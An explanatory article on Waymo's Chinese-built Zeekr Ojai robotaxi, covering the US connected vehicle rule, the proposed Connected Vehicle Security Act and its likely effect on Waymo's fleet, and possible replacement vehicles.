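In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion, including roughly $13 billion from its parent, Alphabet. Electrek reported a valuation of $126 billion, while The Next Web reported $110 billion. The lower figure is most likely the value before the investment, since the two differ by exactly $16 billion. Outside investors, including Sequoia Capital and DST Global, supplied only about a fifth of the money, so Waymo depends heavily on Alphabet.

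In its February post, Waymo described cheaper hardware, high-volume production and economies of scale, but set no date for making a profit. If each ride brings in $17 and costs $8.18, Waymo's target of a million paid rides a week would leave about $460 million a year to cover all other costs, or 6 percent of what Other Bets lost in 2025. Removing the import duty would add only about $70 million a year.

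## May a Chinese-built robotaxi run in the United States, and for how long?

The Ojai can probably run legally in the United States for now. The current federal rule restricts Chinese software and communications equipment in cars, and Waymo says it installs all of the Ojai's software and communications equipment itself, in Arizona. A bill in Congress, as introduced, would ban new imports of the van from January 1, 2027, because of its Chinese origin. It would most likely let Waymo keep running the vans already in service.

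### What the connected vehicle rule restricts

The Commerce Department issued its connected vehicle rule on January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Modern cars have cameras, microphones, satellite positioning and an internet connection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025) warned that China or Russia could use parts made by their companies to extract drivers' personal data or manipulate vehicles remotely.

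The rule covers connectivity hardware, the parts that let a car communicate with the outside world, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and satellite units. It also covers the software that runs those parts and the software that lets a car drive itself. The law firm Akin's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime* (2026) gives the cutoff for connectivity as radio communication above 450 megahertz. Bluetooth and Wi-Fi count because they use 2,400 megahertz or more. A typical tyre-pressure sensor transmits at 315 or 433 megahertz, so it does not count.

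For self-driving equipment, the rule restricts only software. It would allow a Chinese lidar, but not a Chinese program that used the lidar's readings to drive the car.

The restrictions apply to a part if China owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the company that designed, developed, made or supplied it, wherever the factory is. A Chinese company could not avoid them by making its modems in Mexico. The same test would keep Baidu's robotaxis out of America even without tariffs, because Baidu writes their driving software.

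| Restriction | Starts | Effect on the Ojai, if Waymo's account is right |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese driving software | Model year 2027 | None, because Waymo writes the Driver |
| Chinese connectivity software | Model year 2027 | None, because Waymo adds the connection |
| Sales of connected vehicles by Chinese-controlled manufacturers | Model year 2027 | None, because Zeekr's van has no connection when Waymo buys it |
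| Chinese connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for units without a model year | Depends on who makes the modems Waymo installs |

### Does the Ojai comply?

The rule applies to passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (4,536 kilograms), which almost certainly includes a four-passenger minivan. Carmakers usually start building a model year's vehicles during the previous calendar year, so Zeekr is probably already building vans that the software restrictions cover.

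According to Axios, Waymo's defence is that Zeekr supplies only the basic vehicle and Waymo installs its own driving and connectivity technology in Arizona. By that account, a van arriving by ship in Los Angeles can't transmit data, and it has no Chinese self-driving software because only a person can drive it.

The argument is good, but Waymo has sometimes overstated it. It has said that the van leaves the assembly line with no Zeekr software. That can't be literally true, because Zeekr resolved two of its 2025 recalls with new software. Waymo presumably meant that the van has no Zeekr software for driving itself or communicating.

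A modern electric car also needs low-level code, or firmware, to balance its battery cells, control its motor and prevent its wheels from locking. This firmware stays in the van when Waymo adds its own equipment. The rule covers only software that directly enables connectivity or automated driving, and Akin lists firmware among the exclusions, so the rule does not prohibit Chinese firmware, even in the brakes.

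A brake controller with no radio can't communicate with China on its own. It would have to send data through Waymo's computer, where Waymo can monitor and block it. This protects strongly against spying but less so against sabotage, because malicious code can be set to act on a certain date or at a certain mileage without receiving a signal. The rule does little to prevent such sabotage in any car with Chinese-made controllers.

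### Who made it, and who checks?

American safety law treats Zeekr as the manufacturer of the base vehicle and makes Waymo responsible for its own driving software. The connected vehicle rule applies to both companies.

The rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling connected vehicles in the United States and from offering commercial services there with completed self-driving vehicles. Zeekr, for example, could not run its own robotaxi service in Phoenix. Waymo is American, so it would prefer to count as the manufacturer of the finished robotaxi.

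Even if Commerce treated Zeekr as the manufacturer, Waymo could reasonably answer that Zeekr sells a van that can't communicate, while Waymo sells the rides. That answer depends on the van arriving without a working modem or an overlooked Bluetooth chip, which somebody has to confirm.

The rule relies heavily on companies to check their own compliance. Certain importers and manufacturers must send Commerce an annual declaration of conformity certifying that they comply. They can also ask for an advisory opinion on whether the rule covers a planned transaction. There seems to be no public record of Commerce inspecting an Ojai or ruling on it. In *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?*, Fix (2026) reasonably asked who was checking Waymo's claims.

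NHTSA can check a carmaker's safety claims by buying a car and crashing it. Similarly, an independent laboratory could take a base vehicle apart and look for radios. Checking the firmware would be much harder, because the laboratory would need the code and a good idea of what malicious code might look like. Publishing the results of even the radio search would make Waymo's argument far more convincing.

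### Why Polestar and not Waymo?

Fix contrasts Waymo with Polestar, another Geely-tied electric-car brand, which Washington blocked. Unlike Waymo, Polestar sells finished cars to private drivers, with navigation, a phone app and an internet connection. From model year 2027, the rule bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from selling connected cars even if they build them in the United States, so Polestar could not avoid the ban by assembling cars in South Carolina.

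Polestar could in theory copy Waymo's approach and sell cars with no connection, but few people would pay for a premium electric car that could not pair with their phone, and no American company adds the missing equipment before Polestar's cars reach customers.

This explains the legal difference, but how much the two vehicles differ in security depends on the threat. A Polestar gives a Chinese-controlled company a direct connection to the car, and an Ojai should not. If the concern is hidden code in a motor or battery, the two vehicles are much more alike, because Geely companies supply both.

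### What the new bill would change

Senators Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, introduced the Connected Vehicle Security Act, S. 4429, on April 29, 2026. Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, both from Michigan, introduced an identical bill, H.R. 8730, on May 11.

The current rule is based on who made a vehicle's connectivity and driving technology. The U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) would also restrict vehicles based on where they come from. From January 1, 2027, it would ban the import, manufacture or sale in the United States of connected vehicles built or designed in China. It would also ban vehicles from any manufacturer in which Chinese companies hold more than 15 percent of the shares, votes or board seats. The same tests would apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

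The Ojai's Swedish design helps with only one of these tests, because the factory is in China and Zeekr belongs to Geely. Moving production to Sweden would not change Zeekr's ownership, and the bill also counts a vehicle as Chinese if China has jurisdiction over the company that makes or supplies it.

Waymo's defence under the current rule would not work either. The ban would apply whether or not a vehicle had restricted technology on board when it arrived, and even if that technology "will be installed after importation", which seems to describe the work at the plant in Mesa. A vehicle designed to communicate would also count as connected even if someone had disabled or removed the equipment before the vehicle reached the border. Another clause covers vehicles that a company renames or alters to get around the ban, so calling the Zeekr RT an Ojai would not exempt it.

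The minimum penalty for each violation would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $38,000 van, the $1.5 million minimum would apply, which is about 39 times the price. Waymo has treated the tariffs as a cost of doing business, but it would have no reason to treat this penalty the same way, because no robotaxi could earn that much back.

The bill would cover parts as well as whole vehicles. It defines connectivity hardware to include airbags, seatbelts and the electronics that monitor a battery. The current rule does not cover these parts, so the bill would phase in restrictions on them between 2030 and 2032. At least two of the Ojai's airbags come from a supplier in Shanghai.

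### Could Waymo get an exemption?

The bill exempts vehicles that a company imports only for testing and evaluation. Waymo would qualify because it is an American company without large Chinese shareholders, so it could keep importing a few Zeekr vans to test. It could not use them for paid rides, so the exemption would not help it enlarge the fleet.

To import vans for the taxi service, Waymo would need an authorization from the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would have to find "clear and convincing evidence" that the van poses no undue risk of data theft or remote control, and no other risk to national security. The authorization also could not put the integrity of America's industrial base at risk, so Waymo could be refused even if it proved that all the van's code was harmless.

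Congress would also get at least 60 days' notice before the authorization took effect, and during that time it could block the authorization by enacting a joint resolution. At the pace of early 2026, Zeekr would ship about 700 vans in 60 days.

Authorizations that Commerce has already issued under the current rule would generally stay valid until 2032. Oddly, a company that needed special permission for a Chinese product might keep that permission for years, while a company whose product was legal without permission would have nothing to carry over. Waymo mentioned neither an authorization nor an advisory opinion in its statement to Axios. An opinion might not help much anyway, because it would have addressed connectivity and driving technology, not the van's origin.

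### From the committee vote to the December deal

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 22. The Automotive Service Association's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee Advances Connected Vehicle Security Act* (2026) described two amendments. One, by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, added a report to Congress on how to tell used-car buyers when an airbag has gone off and where the replacement came from. The other made technical and clarifying changes. As described there, neither amendment gave Waymo an exemption.

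*Slotkin, Moreno Bill to Protect National & Economic Security from Chinese Vehicles* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) called the support unanimous, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, let the bill move forward while arguing that it covered too much. He warned that it would need substantial revisions before it could become law, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026).

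The bill's sponsors pushed for a full Senate vote in late September, while Chinese President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, was the only holdout, Cappelletti and Tang (2026) reported in *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*. Paul argued that the bill could unfairly cover Mercedes-Benz, because Chinese investors passively own nearly 20 percent of the company, above the 15 percent limit.

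By November 20, Moreno said negotiators had settled all the major issues, including protection for Mercedes, according to Political Wire's *Chinese Automakers Face Possible U.S. Ban* (2026). That protection is unlikely to help Waymo, because passive investors hold a minority of Mercedes, whereas Zeekr is one of Geely's own brands and builds the van in China.

On December 2 the four sponsors announced a deal between the House and Senate, which Slotkin called a deal in principle. Neither chamber had passed the bill as of December 4, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). The House had put it on the agenda for the week of December 7 but had not set a date for the vote.

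The latest House version, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), would ban vehicles primarily designed or manufactured in China, or by a "foreign entity of concern". It kept the January 1 start date. The restrictions would expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary certified that national security still required them. The ban would still cover the Ojai because its factory is in Ningbo.

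The House planned to use a fast procedure that limits debate but needs a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would then have to approve the bill. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If the bill becomes law in December with its start date unchanged, Waymo will have only days or weeks to land its last shipments.

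The Senate's annual defence bill could also limit where the Ojai goes. *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) describes a provision that would keep connected vehicles from adversary nations off military property. If it covered the Ojai, a rider going to the naval base in San Diego would have to get out at the gate.

### Spies or competition?

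Moreno and Slotkin argue that the ban would protect national security and American jobs. Slotkin called a Chinese vehicle "a driving spy machine on wheels" and said its data goes to Beijing. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made a similar argument in the committee's release, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). In the same release, Moreno accused China of "pumping automotive fentanyl into our country", a complaint about cheap cars rather than surveillance.

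The spying argument is stronger for an ordinary Chinese car than for the Ojai. The van records its surroundings in great detail, but Waymo installs the cameras, microphones and data connection. Someone would have to get the data past Waymo's systems to send it to the Chinese government, and a hacker could try that with Waymo's Jaguars too.

Sabotage is a better reason for concern, even if it is unlikely. San Francisco struggled when a power cut affected 829 Waymo vehicles in one day. If hidden code disabled several thousand vans at once, they could block streets in six metropolitan areas. Sabotage would sacrifice Geely's reputation around the world, so China might attempt it only in an extreme crisis. But governments prepare for such crises, and nobody outside the companies can easily rule out sabotage.

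Waymo also depends on China for hardware. If US-China relations collapsed, Beijing could stop Zeekr from shipping vans or spare parts. That would hurt Waymo, but it is not obvious why the US government should protect the company from a business risk it chose to take.

The bill itself offers support to sceptics who see protectionism. Its first finding concerns the car industry's importance to the economy, and the test for an authorization includes harm to American industry. A ban that applies even to a vehicle with entirely American communications and driving software goes beyond what is needed to stop data leaks. *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026) criticizes at length heavily subsidized cars with artificially low prices. Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, called Chinese electric cars "remarkable, high quality at a much lower cost" but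 objected that the subsidies made the competition unfair.

A country may have good trade reasons to protect an industry from subsidized imports, but they apply weakly to the Ojai, because Waymo pays a tariff larger than the van's price and Zeekr doesn't sell the van to American drivers. The sponsors could reply that any exception for a large buyer gives Chinese carmakers a foothold, and that other robotaxi companies would soon ask for the same treatment. That argument for the ban is more persuasive than the claim that an Ojai sends its recordings to Beijing.

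American carmakers have an interest in keeping Chinese rivals out. General Motors applauded the committee vote in a statement published by Senator Elissa Slotkin's office. Other carmakers welcomed the bill in May but wanted to work on its details, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). The United Auto Workers, the Teamsters and the main association of parts suppliers also support the bill. The Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the bill would cost private companies.

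Waymo has avoided publicly opposing the bill. A spokesperson told Axios that the company supports the bill's "broader aims" and intends to comply, and stressed that the Waymo Driver is American. Waymo has reason to be careful, since it needs Congress's help with other rules on driverless cars, but the statement also suggests that it is prepared to lose its supply of Ojais.

### The vans already in the country

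In September, Waymo was on course to have imported 5,000 Zeekr vans by the end of 2026, according to a forecast by the research firm MoffettNathanson that Axios reported. If Waymo could still use all of them, an import ban would limit its growth but not cause an immediate crisis.

The Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026) said at the bill's launch that the bill would ban operating Chinese-made vehicles as well as importing and selling them. But the main ban in the introduced text does not mention operation, and EconoTimes's account of the latest House version lists manufacturing, importing and selling. Vans already carrying passengers therefore seem safe from the automatic ban.

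Under the bill as introduced, the Commerce Department could still order Waymo to stop using its Ojais later, but only after deciding that they posed an undue threat to economic or national security and notifying the company. The bill tells the Commerce Secretary to prohibit specific transactions that pose such a threat, and it defines a transaction broadly enough to include using a vehicle, repairing it or updating its software.

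The legal position is less certain for vans that still lack their sensors on January 1. The bill as introduced would ban the manufacture of Chinese-origin connected vehicles in the United States but does not define manufacture. If installing the Waymo Driver in Mesa counts as manufacture, Waymo might be unable to finish vans it has already paid for.

Waymo benefits under the current rule from saying that it makes the finished robotaxi, but under the bill it might prefer to say that Zeekr finished manufacturing the van in Ningbo and that the work in Mesa only adds equipment. Or it could argue that a robotaxi completed in Arizona by an American company is an American product. Commerce would probably have to settle the question in a ruling, which the bill would require within 45 days of an application.

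Customs records don't list Waymo as the recipient of the vans. If Zeekr still owns some of them in January, selling them to Waymo could be a violation, even though they have been in Arizona for months. Waymo would be wise to complete those purchases before the end of the year.

If Waymo can finish and use all 5,000 vans, it will have about 8,700 vehicles, including some 3,700 Jaguars. At 24 rides a day each, they could provide about 1.46 million rides a week, well above the company's target of a million. Repairs and accidents would reduce the actual number, but the vans would give Waymo time to introduce another model. The bill as introduced would also allow imports of restricted hardware to repair vehicles from before model year 2030, so Waymo could still replace a faulty Chinese airbag.

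### What could replace the Ojai?

The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is the most likely replacement, though it was still in testing in September. Hyundai builds it in Georgia, which avoids the duty on Chinese imports and the bill's country-of-origin test. Waymo must finish testing the Ioniq 5 before it can carry passengers without a driver, and Waymo will also need permission to charge for rides in California.

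The Ioniq 5 would be less convenient than the Ojai for a passenger with a walking frame or two large suitcases, because it is designed for private drivers and has hinged doors and an ordinary cabin. Waymo would also depend again on a model whose production relies on sales to private buyers, as it did with the Jaguar. The Ioniq 5 sells in large numbers, so its supply is safer for now.

Toyota's electric bZ4X, planned for 2027, would give Waymo another non-Chinese option, but it is unlikely to help with a shortage early that year.

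Waymo could also try to have another company build the Ojai in the United States. Magna, its partner in Mesa, already makes cars for other brands in Austria. An American factory run by a company without large Chinese shareholders would address the most obvious objections, and the van's designers worked in Sweden. But the van uses Geely's platform, and Akin notes that Commerce could interpret the ban on vehicles "designed within" China broadly. Preparing the factory would also take years, and by then the restrictions on battery electronics and airbags might be close to taking effect.

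If the United States bars the van, Waymo could send future production abroad, as Axios suggests. Possible markets include London and Tokyo, where the American duty and proposed ban would not apply. People drive on the left in both cities, so Zeekr would presumably have to move the steering wheel.
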